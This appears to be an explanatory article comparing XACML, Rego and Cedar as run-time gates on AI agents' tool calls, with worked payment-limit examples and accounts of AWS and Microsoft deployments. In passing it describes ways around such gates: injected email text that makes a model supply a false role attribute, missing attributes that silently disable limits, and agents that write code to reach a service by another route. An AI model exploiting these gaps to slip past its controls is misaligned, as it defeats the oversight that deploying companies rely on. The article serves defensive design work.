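# Can attribute-based policy languages constrain what AI agents do at run time?

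## What is an attribute-based policy, and what would it mean to constrain an agent with one?

An attribute-based policy is a set of rules that a computer system uses to allow or refuse requests based on who is asking, what they want to do, which file or account it affects, and the circumstances. Each of these facts is recorded as an attribute, which is a name paired with a value, such as `role = accountant` or `amount = 320`. Security engineers developed this approach, called attribute-based access control, to control how people and programs open records or change data inside an organisation. The main languages for writing these policies are XACML, an XML-based standard first released in 2003, and the newer Rego and Cedar.

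Companies now put the same kind of policy between AI agents and their tools. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action while the program runs, depending on what it has just read. People therefore have to write the policy before they know what actions the agent will attempt.

### The agent loop

Most agents run on a simple cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a description of the available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In one of Bolin's examples, the tool is `shell` and the argument is a command that prints a file. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt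 and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single turn may take hundreds of tool calls.

The model on its own produces only text. The surrounding program must carry out the model's call before an email goes out or money moves, so a check can run between the request and its effect. A gate is any check that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect.

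An office assistant built on this loop might have tools to read files, read its user's calendar, send email and make payments. Its user types, "Pay the printer's invoice and set up a call with them next week." In one run, the assistant opens the invoice, pays it, reads the calendar and emails the printer possible times for the call. In another, it reads the calendar first, emails the times, opens the invoice, finds no account number and emails again to ask for one. The sequence of actions in a run is called that run's trace.

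The same request can produce two different traces partly because the world changes between runs, such as when a new email arrives or a file is edited. Traces also differ when nothing else has changed, because the program samples the model's output from a probability distribution and every early difference becomes part of the prompt for later steps. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, isolated this effect with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models each ran 19 tasks ten times, producing 1,140 traces. Many of the tasks were office work with email, contacts and calendars. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two runs of the same task averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The argument score is zero at any step where the two runs call different tools, so the 0.69 partly reflects differences already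 included in the 0.87.

Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in arguments and task failure, and calls the variation benign. It may matter more for a policy, because a company wants to limit arguments such as the amount of a payment or the address on an email.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found similar variety in a simpler agent that could only search, retrieve a document and answer. Over 8,000 runs, ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 distinct action sequences with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, and both experiments used settings that let the output vary, so the exact numbers will not carry over to an agent that a company installs today, though the variation probably will. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats randomness as inherent in agents of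 this type. Even a model that always gave the same output for the same prompt would take different actions in a different inbox.

### A policy as a function

The standard definition of attribute-based access control comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that grants or denies a subject's request to perform an operation on an object. The decision depends on attributes of the subject and object, environmental conditions such as the time of day, and a set of policies that refer to these. The subject can be a "non-person entity" such as an autonomous service, so an AI agent fits the scheme as it stands.

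Older methods used less information. An access control list names the people who may open a file, and a role-based system grants permissions to everyone with a certain job. Hu and colleagues treat both as special cases of attribute-based control that look at a single attribute, identity or role. When a decision depends on several things at once, such as a job, a location and a recent training course, administrators have to create a new role for each combination. With attributes, a hospital can write one rule that lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. The rule also covers a nurse practitioner who joins cardiology next month, without anyone editing it.

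In mathematical terms a policy is a function from attributes to a decision. If *r* is a request, a $500 payment limit looks like this:

P(*r*) = deny, if *r*.action = pay and *r*.amount > 500.

Other rules specify when to permit a request. Real policy languages also need results for cases where the policies yield neither decision. XACML has four possible results: permit, deny, "not applicable" when no policy covers the request, and "indeterminate" when evaluation fails.

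A policy is a function, so the same attributes always give the same decision. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes this a requirement for any rule on agents, because an auditor must be able to recompute a decision from the recorded inputs. If a gate allows the assistant's payment on Monday and blocks it on Tuesday under an unchanged policy, some attribute was different on Tuesday. Two situations that differ only in a fact that is not among the attributes also get the same decision, however much that fact matters to the company.

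### One payment request, from call to decision

Suppose the assistant's model produces a call to pay $320 to Marlow Print. The company permits a payment if the amount is at most $500 and the user the assistant is acting for has a purchasing role. The data-flow model in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) divides the handling of such a request into 14 steps, and most systems of this type follow roughly the same sequence.

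An administrator has already written the policy and loaded it into the decision point, which evaluates policies. The tool call first reaches the enforcement point, which sits in front of the payment service and holds the call. A context handler then translates the request into attributes: `action = pay`, `amount = 320`, `recipient = Marlow Print`, `user = d.ruiz`.

The decision point now needs the user's role, which the tool call does not contain. The context handler requests it from an information point, the component that supplies attributes. The information point looks up d.ruiz in the staff directory and returns `role = purchasing`. Both conditions hold, so the decision point returns "permit". The enforcement point carries out any duties that came with the decision, such as writing a log entry, and releases the call to the payment service.

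At $620, the answer would have been "deny", and the payment service would not have received the call. The program would typically return the refusal to the model as the tool's output, and the loop would continue with the refusal in the prompt.

The decision in this case depends on two values from different sources. The amount comes from the model's own call, which is safe as long as the payment service acts on that same number, because misstating it would not get around the rule. The role has to come from the directory. If the model could fill it in, a stranger's email could defeat the rule by getting the model to write `role = purchasing`.

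Whether access is granted also depends on the enforcement point. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (Margheri, Masi and colleagues, 2016), which presents a formally defined language related to XACML, distinguishes the decision from the "enforced decision". The two can differ because the enforcement point may fail to carry out the duties that came with the decision. XACML itself requires the enforcement point to refuse access if it cannot interpret or perform such a duty.

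### Three questions that are easy to run together

A claim that policy languages can or cannot constrain agents may be about whether the language can state the constraint, whether anyone can supply the facts it needs, or whether the decision can take effect in time. Hu and colleagues separate the language from the facts when they say that the only limits on attribute-based policies are the computational language and "the richness of the available attributes".

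A company might forbid payments to any supplier its lawyers are investigating. This rule is easy to write in any of the three languages because it tests only one attribute, `recipient.under_investigation`.

If the investigation is recorded only in a lawyer's notes, the information point has nothing to return, and rewriting the rule in a more powerful language would not help. The company needs a list that somebody keeps up to date.

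Even if it has one, the gate must still sit in the path of the payment. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish evaluating a policy before an action executes from evaluating it afterwards on the logs, which can reveal a violation but not prevent it. A company may have only the logs, for instance when it rents an agent from an outside service that gives it no way to intercept actions. Kaptein and colleagues also distinguish a gate that the agent consults voluntarily, and may skip, from one that every action has to pass through. Even a compulsory gate works only if there is no other route to the payment service, and an agent that can write and run code may find one.

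### Specifying what an agent will do, and bounding what it may do

Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its job requires. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply this principle to an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their question mixes two tasks.

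Specifying an agent's behaviour means laying down which actions it will take and in what order, as the programmer of an ordinary payroll program does. Bounding its behaviour means ruling out some sequences of actions and leaving the agent free to choose among the rest. The experiments by Yagubyan and Mehta count against specification, because if ten runs give three different sequences, there is no single sequence to write down. Bounding remains possible, because a $500 limit applies equally to a payment that nobody foresaw. Kaptein and colleagues argue that nobody can fully govern agents at design time, but they still propose bounding them with fixed rules that a person writes in advance and a gate evaluates at every step.

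An instruction in the prompt makes some traces less likely without removing any, as Kaptein and colleagues put it, so it neither specifies nor bounds what the agent does. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that buys a flight. If the user pastes a credit card number into the prompt and tells the agent to keep to a budget, staying within that budget depends entirely on the model's reliability and its resistance to manipulation. A booking service can instead store the card and enforce a spending limit, which holds whatever the model produces.

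Unpredictability still matters when someone has to decide how tight the bound should be. Applying least privilege requires some idea of what the job involves. If the assistant has a $500 limit, it cannot handle a routine $700 invoice, and a frustrated manager will eventually raise the limit for everything. A gate that blocked every action would prevent every violation but would be useless. Kaptein and colleagues account for this trade-off in their formal objective, which is to complete as much work as possible while keeping expected violations within a fixed limit. Next Generation Access Control, an attribute-based standard that Booth and colleagues are considering for agents, lets events trigger policy changes so that the bound can move during the work, but someone must still choose those changes in advance.

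### Six constraints on an office assistant

The company that runs the office assistant wants the following to hold, whatever the user asks for and whatever the assistant happens to read.

1. The assistant makes no payment above $500.
2. It pays no recipient more than $1,000 in a day.
3. It sends no email outside the company after reading a confidential file in the same session.
4. A notice to the finance team follows every payment.
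5. It sends no email containing personal data to a recipient whom the company has not approved.
6. The meeting times it offers do not depend on why a slot in the calendar is busy.

These constraints are of different kinds. A session here is one conversation between the user and the assistant, including all its tool calls. The daily total in constraint 2 covers all sessions that day, so two payments of $500 to Marlow Print in the morning use up the allowance for the afternoon, even if the user opens a new conversation.

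Constraint 3 applies to any outside email, regardless of content. If the assistant reads a confidential merger plan and then emails a café to order sandwiches, it breaks the constraint. Constraint 5 depends on what the email contains, whatever the assistant read earlier, so emailing a home address to an unapproved supplier is a breach even if the user typed the address in. Constraint 4 sets no deadline for the notice.

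Constraint 6 protects the user's privacy from people who ask for a meeting. Suppose the user is busy on Tuesday at ten, and the assistant can see what the entry is. It might be a dentist's appointment or an interview for another job. The assistant may take into account that the slot is occupied, but it must offer the same times in either case. Otherwise a colleague who notices that the assistant is more reluctant to schedule over one Tuesday appointment than another could begin to guess the reason.

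## What can XACML, Rego and Cedar say about a single action?

Constraint 1, the $500 limit on payments, suits an attribute-based policy well. The decision depends only on the action and amount in a single request, so the gate doesn't need a record of earlier payments. XACML, Rego and Cedar can all express this limit, but they differ in what happens when the amount is missing and in how much else they can check about the payment.

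A limit alone permits nothing, so the examples below also permit payments for users in the purchasing team. Amounts are in whole dollars.

### XACML

An XACML rule has an effect, either permit or deny, and a target, which compares attributes of the request with fixed values. It may also have a condition, a true-or-false expression built from the standard's functions for arithmetic, dates, text and sets. If the target matches and the condition is true, the rule returns its effect. Otherwise it returns "not applicable", or "indeterminate" if an error prevents evaluation.

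Here is constraint 1 in XACML 3.0, with the long identifiers shortened and the data types left out. (OASIS has also drafted a version 4.0.)

```xml
<Rule Effect="Deny">
  <Target><AnyOf><AllOf>
    <Match MatchId="string-equal">
      <AttributeValue>pay</AttributeValue>
      <AttributeDesignator AttributeId="action-id" MustBePresent="true"/>
    </Match>
    <Match MatchId="integer-less-than">
      <AttributeValue>500</AttributeValue>
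      <AttributeDesignator AttributeId="amount" MustBePresent="true"/>
    </Match>
  </AllOf></AnyOf></Target>
</Rule>
```

An XACML matching function takes the fixed value first and the attribute second, so `integer-less-than` tests whether 500 is less than the amount. Someone who wants to deny payments above $500 and picks `integer-greater-than` gets a rule that denies payments below $500 instead.

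For a payment of $400, the second match fails, so the deny rule is not applicable. The purchasing team's rule returns "permit", and no other rule contradicts it. For $600, both matches succeed and the deny rule returns "deny", while the purchasing team's rule still returns "permit".

Every XACML policy specifies a combining algorithm to settle such conflicts. With deny-overrides, a single "deny" is enough to block the $600 payment, whereas permit-overrides allows it because the other rule permits it. First-applicable uses the result of the first rule that applies, so the order of the rules can change the outcome. Companies can also define their own algorithms. Readers therefore can't tell from the $500 rule alone whether the limit holds.

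The decision then goes to the enforcement point, for which OASIS defines three types. A deny-biased enforcement point grants access only on "permit". A permit-biased one refuses only on "deny", so an action that no rule covers goes ahead. For the basic type, the standard leaves the behaviour undefined when the decision is "not applicable" or "indeterminate". The choice of type is not part of the policy, but it may matter more than most of the rules because an agent will eventually attempt something that no rule covers.

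### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source decision point. *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (Fuchs, 2025) traces Rego to Datalog, a logic language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. Running a program means working out what follows from them. In Rego, the facts are structured documents. `input` holds the request, and `data` holds background information such as a list of approved suppliers.

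```rego
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "pay"
    "purchasing" in input.user.teams
    input.amount <= 500
}
```

This rule makes `allow` true only if every line inside the braces holds. A policy can have several rules named `allow`, and any one of them is enough to make it true. At $400, all three lines hold, so `allow` is true. At $600, the last line fails and no other rule makes `allow` true, so the default applies.

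Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cedar* that Rego has no built-in notion of allowing or denying, not even a special meaning for the word `allow`, so each team makes its own conventions and later readers have to work them out. But Rego offers much of what a general programming language does, including rules that can refer to other rules, loop over lists, and count or add up what they find.

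Rego has no unlimited loops, and Open Policy Agent rejects any rule that depends on itself, directly or through other rules. Fuchs describes such restrictions as deliberate, because they ensure that every evaluation ends with an answer. Cutler and colleagues mention searching with "recursive rules", but their Rego code finds the members of nested teams with a built-in function, `graph.reachable`.

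Fuchs also classifies Rego as a language whose attributes all arrive with the request. They usually do, but Open Policy Agent's built-in `http.send` function lets a rule query another server during evaluation. A payment rule could ask the accounting system for a supplier's current status instead of relying on last night's copy. An auditor who wants to recompute the decision then needs a record of the reply as well as the request. The supplier's status can still change between the check and the payment.

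### Cedar

Amazon Web Services developed Cedar and published it as open source. Every request has a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context (other facts about the request). Each policy permits or forbids requests.

```cedar
permit (principal in Team::"purchasing",
        action == Action::"pay", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 };
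```

The principal here is the user for whom the assistant acts. A $400 payment satisfies only the first policy, so Cedar allows it. A $600 payment satisfies both, and Cedar denies it because, under its fixed rule for combining policies, any satisfied `forbid` overrides every `permit`. Cedar also denies any request that satisfies no `permit`. XACML can behave the same way, but only if someone picks the right combining algorithm and enforcement point.

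Principals and resources are entities, which have attributes and can belong to nested groups. The `in` operator checks every level of nesting, so an employee in a regional buying team inside the purchasing team also satisfies the first policy.

Cedar policies cannot change data, call other systems or contain general loops. Evaluation always ends, and the order of the policies does not affect the result. Cutler and colleagues give a short grammar with comparisons, basic arithmetic, and/or/not, if-then-else, simple text patterns, tests for whether an attribute exists, and tests for whether a set contains certain members. It has no operation that adds up the members of a set or applies a comparison to each of them.

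This small vocabulary makes Cedar fast. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, found it 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego across three example applications. All three relied on nested groups, which Cedar has built in and Rego must compute. In a file-sharing application with 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, the median decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. Both times are negligible for an agent whose model takes seconds to produce each call, so speed is a weak reason to choose between them here.

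### A payment with no amount

Suppose the payment service also accepts a call such as "pay invoice 118 in full". The call contains no amount, so the policy has none to check unless the context handler looks up the invoice. The outcome then depends on how the policy writer phrased the limit. The table shows six versions, for a user in the purchasing team.

| The limit as written | $400 | $600 | No amount |
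|---|---|---|---|
| XACML deny rule with `MustBePresent="false"` | permit | deny | permit |
| XACML deny rule with `MustBePresent="true"` | permit | deny | indeterminate |
| Rego, `allow` requires `input.amount <= 500` | allow | deny | deny |
| Rego, `allow` requires `not over_limit`, which is true if `input.amount > 500` | allow | deny | allow |
| Cedar, `forbid` when `context.amount > 500` | allow | deny | allow |
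| Cedar, `forbid` unless `context has amount && context.amount <= 500` | allow | deny | deny |

All six pass the obvious tests at $400 and $600, and three of them let an invoice of any size through.

The cause differs slightly between the languages. In XACML, a missing attribute gives an empty collection of values unless the writer marks it as required. Nothing in an empty collection exceeds 500, so the deny rule does not match. If the attribute is marked as required, the result is "indeterminate", which a deny-biased enforcement point treats as a refusal. The decision point can also return a status code that lists the missing attribute, and the enforcement point may then look up the amount and resubmit the request. In Rego, a comparison with a missing value is undefined, so `over_limit` is undefined too and `not over_limit` is true. In Cedar, the comparison raises an error. *How We Built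 Cedar* (2024) explains that a policy that raises an error is ignored in the decision, so the limit is not enforced if that policy is the `forbid`.

Cedar has an optional validator that catches many of these errors in advance. The company supplies a schema that describes the attributes each type of request may carry. If the schema lists the amount as optional, the validator rejects the fifth version in the table, because the policy reads an attribute without testing that it exists. The writer might then change the condition to `context has amount && context.amount > 500`. The validator accepts this, but the payment without an amount still goes through. The validator can show that a policy will not fail with an error, but someone still has to decide how the policy should treat a missing value.

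### A payment with many lines

The languages differ more on a tool that pays several suppliers in one call. The call contains a list of lines, each with its own amount, and the company wants to cap each line at $500 and the batch total at $500. Both limits apply to a single action, so the gate still needs no record of earlier actions.

In Rego, the batch limit needs one calculation:

```rego
total := sum([line.amount | some line in input.lines])
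```

The expression in square brackets collects the amounts from every line, and `sum` adds them up. The `allow` rule can then require `total <= 500`. With curly brackets, Rego would build a set, which keeps only one copy of equal values, so two lines of $300 would total $300 and pass.

XACML can enforce the limit on each line without a new rule. An attribute may have several values, and a match succeeds if any one of them passes the test, so the deny rule shown earlier already blocks a batch that contains a $600 line. A limit on the total is harder to enforce, because XACML can add numbers that the policy names one by one but has no standard function that adds up a collection of unknown size. The standard allows the company to write an extension function for this. Alternatively, if the company's decision point supports XPath, an optional query language for XML, a query can select the batch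 only when its lines sum to more than 500.

Cedar can't express either limit over a list of unknown length. The program that builds the request has to calculate the largest line and the total and pass them in as `context.largestLine` and `context.total`. Each limit is then one short comparison. Fuchs sees this as a general limitation of both XACML and Cedar, whose users must do any additional computation in the calling system.

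The calculation takes only a few lines of ordinary code, which someone has to write correctly once. But it moves part of the rule out of the policy. An auditor who reads `context.total > 500` has to trust that the total includes every line item, because Cedar's own tools cannot check that.

### Checking every possible request

Cedar's restrictions make it possible to check a policy against every request it could receive. A company that tests payments of $400 and $600 learns only about those two cases. If it has 200 policies, several of which permit payments for different teams, it may want to know whether any combination of them allows a larger payment.

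Cutler and colleagues built a compiler that translates Cedar policies into logical formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To check constraint 1, the company would ask the solver for a request *r* and a set of entity data *E* such that

Allowed(*r*, *E*) and *r*.action = pay and *r*.context.amount > 500.

If the solver finds such values, they describe a request that breaks the limit. If it proves that none exist, the policies allow no request that fits the schema to make a payment above $500.

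The same method compares two versions of a policy by looking for a request that one version allows and the other denies. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a to-do list application lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and a separate policy forbids interns from creating lists. A developer merges the two into a single policy that looks equivalent. The solver finds that an intern who could see his own lists before the change no longer can.

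Solvers do not always reach an answer, particularly on formulas that contain statements about every member of an infinite collection. Cedar's rule that no group may contain itself, directly or through other groups, seems to require such a statement. Without the rule, the solver can report false alarms in which teams A and B contain each other, but if the formula states the rule for all possible groups, the solver may never finish. Because a policy without loops can refer to only a finite number of entities, Cutler and colleagues' compiler states the rule for those entities alone, which is enough.

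When a solver compares two Cedar policies that have passed the validator, it provably finds no difference if and only if the policies agree on every well-formed request and set of entity data. In tests on three applications, translating the policies and running the solver took 75 milliseconds on average, so a company could run the check every time someone edits a policy.

This is a substantial benefit for agents because the solver's answer also covers payments that nobody foresaw, including those an attacker suggests to the model. But the answer protects the company's money only if the payment service sends the amount stated in the request.

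XACML and Rego have no analysis tools as complete as Cedar's. Margheri and colleagues note that XACML lacks a formally defined meaning, which makes such tools hard to build. Cutler and colleagues found that earlier tools covered only parts of XACML. They expect an analyser for Rego to be difficult too, because Rego is based on Datalog, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

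### How much of a written rulebook fits

A payment limit is easy to express in a policy language because it is already a number. Companies mostly write their rules in prose, and many are less exact. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the requirements in three test suites for agents, covering areas such as airline bookings and medical records. They judged that ordinary program checks could enforce 74 percent of the requirements, and that 95 percent of these needed only simple checks. One example is an airline's rule that an agent may not help once the customer has flown any part of a trip. The 74 percent covers every kind of check a programmer might add, including changes to the tools themselves, so it is an upper estimate of what a policy language could enforce.

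Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tested Cedar with a system that automatically translates written instructions into policies. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, drafts the policies from the agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the rulebook. Cedar's tools check the draft for errors, contradictions and rules that can never apply. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assesses whether the policies match the text, and Gemini 3 Pro revises them in response.

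The rulebook was for an agent that reads and updates patients' medical records in MedAgentBench, a set of simulated clinical tasks that has no safety rules of its own. Hong and colleagues had written the 88 rules, starting from a draft by GPT-5.2, and programmed checks for 23 of them by hand. The rulebook is therefore a realistic imitation of a hospital's, but no hospital uses it.

Mondl and colleagues used recordings of earlier runs to work out which ones Cedar would have blocked, without running the agent again. None of the 300 runs of ordinary tasks, where the handwritten checks were already active, broke any of those 23 rules, but Cedar would have blocked 56 percent of the runs. It would have blocked 86 percent of the 49 runs with prompts meant to manipulate the agent. They conclude that their policies cover more of the rulebook than the handwritten checks do.

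The block rate is a poor measure of that, because a policy that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Cedar would have blocked between 94 and 100 percent of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, depending on the tools the agent had. The most frequent causes were two rules that require the user's confirmation before any write, with 416 denials each. A live agent could have asked for confirmation and tried again, but these runs were recordings. Hong and colleagues ran live agents with their checks switched on and found that the agents completed at least as many tasks as before, partly because a refusal prompted them to try a safe alternative. Mondl and colleagues did not measure completed tasks.

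They published their policies but do not state what share of the 88 rules these cover. Nineteen of the policies cite a passage in the rulebook as their source, and together they cite 17 numbered points. According to a comment in the files, the rulebook has 56 points in total, apparently fewer than the 88 rules because some points contain several rules. By that count, the Cedar policies cover about 30 percent of the rulebook. Another 20 policies copy checks from the program behind the agent's tools, such as the requirement that a new prescription have the status "active".

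Only 7 of the 19 depend on the tool call alone. The other 12 also need session state, meaning facts about the run so far, such as whether the previous tool call failed. A separate Python program computes these facts and passes them to Cedar as attributes.

Several policies that fit the language enforce less than the rulebook asks:

- The rulebook allows the use of health data only for patient care. The Cedar policy checks that the call contains `"purpose":"patient care"`, but the model fills in that field, so an agent that retrieves records for another reason passes if it writes those two words.
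- "Retrieve only what's needed" became a limit of 50 records per query. The number is the researchers' own, and a query for 40 records that nobody needs is acceptable.
- A prescription must give the timing, route and dose for every entry in its list of instructions. Cedar cannot go through the list, so the Python program reduces it to a single attribute, `dosing_complete`. According to a comment in the files, that attribute is true if at least one entry is complete, which would let a prescription with one complete and one incomplete entry through.

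Two of the policies also combine to block every routine order that includes a priority. One forbids the priority "stat", meaning immediate, unless the user asked for urgency. The other, copied from the tools, forbids every priority except "stat". The checks for contradictions did not remove this pair, perhaps because an urgent order can still satisfy both. A person could find the problem by using the solver to check whether any routine order with a priority can pass.

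The published set also begins with a policy that permits everything, which cancels Cedar's default of denying what no policy covers. Many of the prohibitions apply only if the session attributes exist, because they take the form `context has session && ...`. If the Python program fails to supply those attributes, the rule against switching to a different patient has no effect. The confirmation rule has the opposite form, so it blocks the write when they are missing.

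The researchers left out four of the rulebook's eight sections, which cover how the agent presents itself, reasons about clinical questions, describes its work and refuses misuse. They also left out individual rules from the other sections, including one against claiming a task is complete without checking and one against filling in details the user never gave. Some of these omitted rules concern what the agent tells the user, which involves no tool call for the gate to intercept. The rule about invented details does concern a tool call, but a dosage the model made up looks the same in the request as one the doctor specified.

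## How are these languages applied to agents today, and which actions do they reach?

The $500 limit has no effect until a program intercepts the assistant's tool calls, turns each one into an authorization request and enforces the decision. Amazon, Microsoft and others now supply such programs. They differ in which facts they pass to the policy and which of the agent's actions they intercept.

### Amazon's gateway

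Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a group of services from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents. One of them, AgentCore Gateway, is a server between an agent and its tools. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Companies can attach Cedar policies to the gateway, a feature that became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

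With policies attached, the gateway blocks every tool call that no policy permits. It builds each Cedar request from the call and from an access token that identifies the user. AWS's *Policy Overview* works through a $450 refund. The same translation, applied to the assistant's payment of $320 to Marlow Print, would look like this:

| Part of the Cedar request | Where the gateway gets it | Value |
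|---|---|---|
| Principal | user identifier in the token | `d.ruiz` |
| Tags on the principal | other claims in the token | `role = purchasing` |
| Action | name of the tool | `PaymentTool___pay` |
| Resource | the gateway itself | the gateway's identifier |
| `context.input` | arguments of the tool call | `amount = 320`, `recipient = Marlow Print` |

Constraint 1 carries over almost unchanged. The company's login system supplies the role through the token, and AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model cannot manipulate a role supplied this way. But someone who leaves the purchasing team may keep the role until the token expires. Gateways that use AWS's own identity system instead of OAuth, the usual standard for these tokens, give Cedar an identifier but no role.

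It is harder to give the policy facts about the supplier, because the resource in the request is the gateway, not the supplier's account. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy cannot define new kinds of entity or read any context except the tool's arguments, although other AWS pages show policies that read the current time. The rule against paying suppliers under investigation therefore has no `under_investigation` attribute to test. The company could list those suppliers by name in the Cedar policy, which has room for a few hundred names under the 10-kilobyte cap in AWS's *Limitations*, or it could make the check inside the payment tool.

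AgentCore now supports policies written in Dogwood as well as Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Dogwood extends Cedar with rules that can refer to earlier actions in a session and to scores from models that screen content.

When a policy denies a call, the gateway returns a tool result marked as an error, whose text gives policy enforcement as the reason. The gateway also hides tools that the policies would never let this user call. The payment tool stays on the list because some payments are allowed, but a particular payment may still be denied.

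AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* describes a more serious limit. The gateway evaluates policies only for an MCP server's tools (functions to call), and always allows access to its "resources" (data to read) and ready-made prompts. To enforce constraint 3, which depends on whether the assistant has read a confidential file, the company would have to offer its files through a tool rather than as resources.

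An attached policy may also block nothing, because a company can set a single policy, or the whole engine, to record decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends this for trying out a rule on real traffic, and the service counts the requests for which the rule would have changed the decision. Like the recorded runs in Mondl and colleagues' experiment, this count does not show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

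### Why Amazon keeps the decision outside the model

AWS treats the model as an untrusted part of the system when explaining why it chose Cedar. Models make mistakes without showing any uncertainty, and they do not reliably distinguish instructions from data, so text in an email can redirect them. Prompt instructions and training can fail in the same ways. A check in the program that executes the tool calls does not depend on the model following instructions.

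AWS also considers three alternatives. A fixed workflow is predictable but lacks the adaptability that is the reason for using an agent. Human approval of every step leads people to approve without reading. Checks written into each tool are more robust than prompts, but they are scattered across many programs, and an auditor has to find and read them all.

Checks inside tools can be as far out of the model's reach as a gateway is, so the case against them is mostly about administration. AWS, which sells the gateway, also recommends checks in the services behind it. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes an example in which sales and finance staff share one agent. The agent passes on the user's identity, and the database returns only records from that user's department, whatever the agent requests. Such a check also covers requests that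 reach the database by other routes.

### Microsoft's points in the loop

A gateway in front of the tools has no contact with the rest of the agent loop. Microsoft complains that Open Policy Agent and Cedar have no notion of when in the loop to consult them, what facts to collect or how to carry out the answer. Its Agent Control Specification, published in June 2026 with a working implementation, defines eight points at which the program running the agent can ask for a decision:

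- when the agent starts and when it shuts down
- when the user's input arrives
- before and after each call to the model
- before and after each tool call
- before the final response leaves the agent.

At each point the program passes in a snapshot of the current context, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data so far. Classifiers or other models can add annotations. The specification defines a standard format for sending all this to a policy engine. The engine returns a decision to allow, warn, deny or escalate, which can include redactions. The specification also sets out what happens when the policy or one of its inputs fails, with refusal as the safe default.

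The extra points let a policy cover more. A check after a tool call could keep a confidential file out of the model's prompt. Mondl and colleagues left the medical agent's rule against claiming that a task is complete without verifying it out of their Cedar policies. A check on the final response could cover that rule, but the policy would still need an attribute recording whether the agent had verified completion.

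Microsoft overstates the weakness of older methods when it argues that traditional access control can check only whether a credential allows a call to a resource, and not whether the call is still safe given everything the agent has read. Its specification passes the session's history to an ordinary Rego policy as input, so Rego could already express the second check. The missing part was a program that supplied the facts at the right moment.

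That program must include any relevant earlier events in the snapshot, because the specification doesn't store them. If the snapshot omits an earlier file read, the decision won't account for it. The program must also enforce the decision. Amazon's gateway intercepts fewer kinds of event, but it runs separately from the agent's code.

### Lists of resources and open-ended tasks

South and colleagues raise a different complaint, about the languages themselves. They distinguish resource scoping, which limits the files, tools and services an agent may use, from task scoping, which limits what it may do with them. Structured languages such as XACML suit resources, which can be listed and grouped. They are less flexible for tasks, especially open-ended ones that can't be described as a set of operations. Policies also grow long when there are many resources and tasks, and each new digital system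 needs its own policy.

Suppose a user asks an AI office assistant to set up a call with Marlow Print, a printing company. A policy can allow the assistant to read the calendar and send emails to addresses at Marlow Print. But it cannot easily limit those emails to arranging the call, so it would also allow an email haggling over last month's invoice.

South and colleagues nevertheless recommend resource scoping as the foundation. Plain-language permissions are easier to write and can capture nuance, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" means different things in different settings, and a model that interprets it may be wrong or manipulated. Resource limits hold even then, and they block every task that needs a resource the policy doesn't allow. To make the policy easier to write, a model can translate the user's wishes into structured rules, which the user then reviews.

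AWS now sells a version of that arrangement. Its Greenlight service, in preview in December 2026, uses a language model to draft policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight flags conflicting rules and shows teams which recorded calls a change would block. Machine drafting makes long policies easier to write, but they are still sets of conditions on tool calls.

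### An agent that proposes its own policy

Another response is to write a new policy for each task. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Under OAuth, a user approves a program's access to a service, and an authorization server issues a token that lists the program's permissions, called scopes. Liu and colleagues argue that scopes suit agents badly. An agent told to find and buy a laptop may compare prices, look for coupons, fill a cart and pay, in an order that nobody knows in advance. Broad scopes give the agent too much power, while narrow ones repeatedly interrupt its work.

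In this scheme, the agent sends a Rego policy with its request for authorization. The office assistant might propose a policy that lets it pay Marlow Print up to $500. The authorization server checks that the policy is valid Rego without dangerous functions, then decides whether the limits are appropriate, perhaps after asking the user. If they are, it issues a token that carries the policy. The payment service then evaluates the policy on every request the assistant makes. If a request falls outside the policy, the service can return a description of the authorization needed, and the assistant can choose a more limited action or request authorization again.

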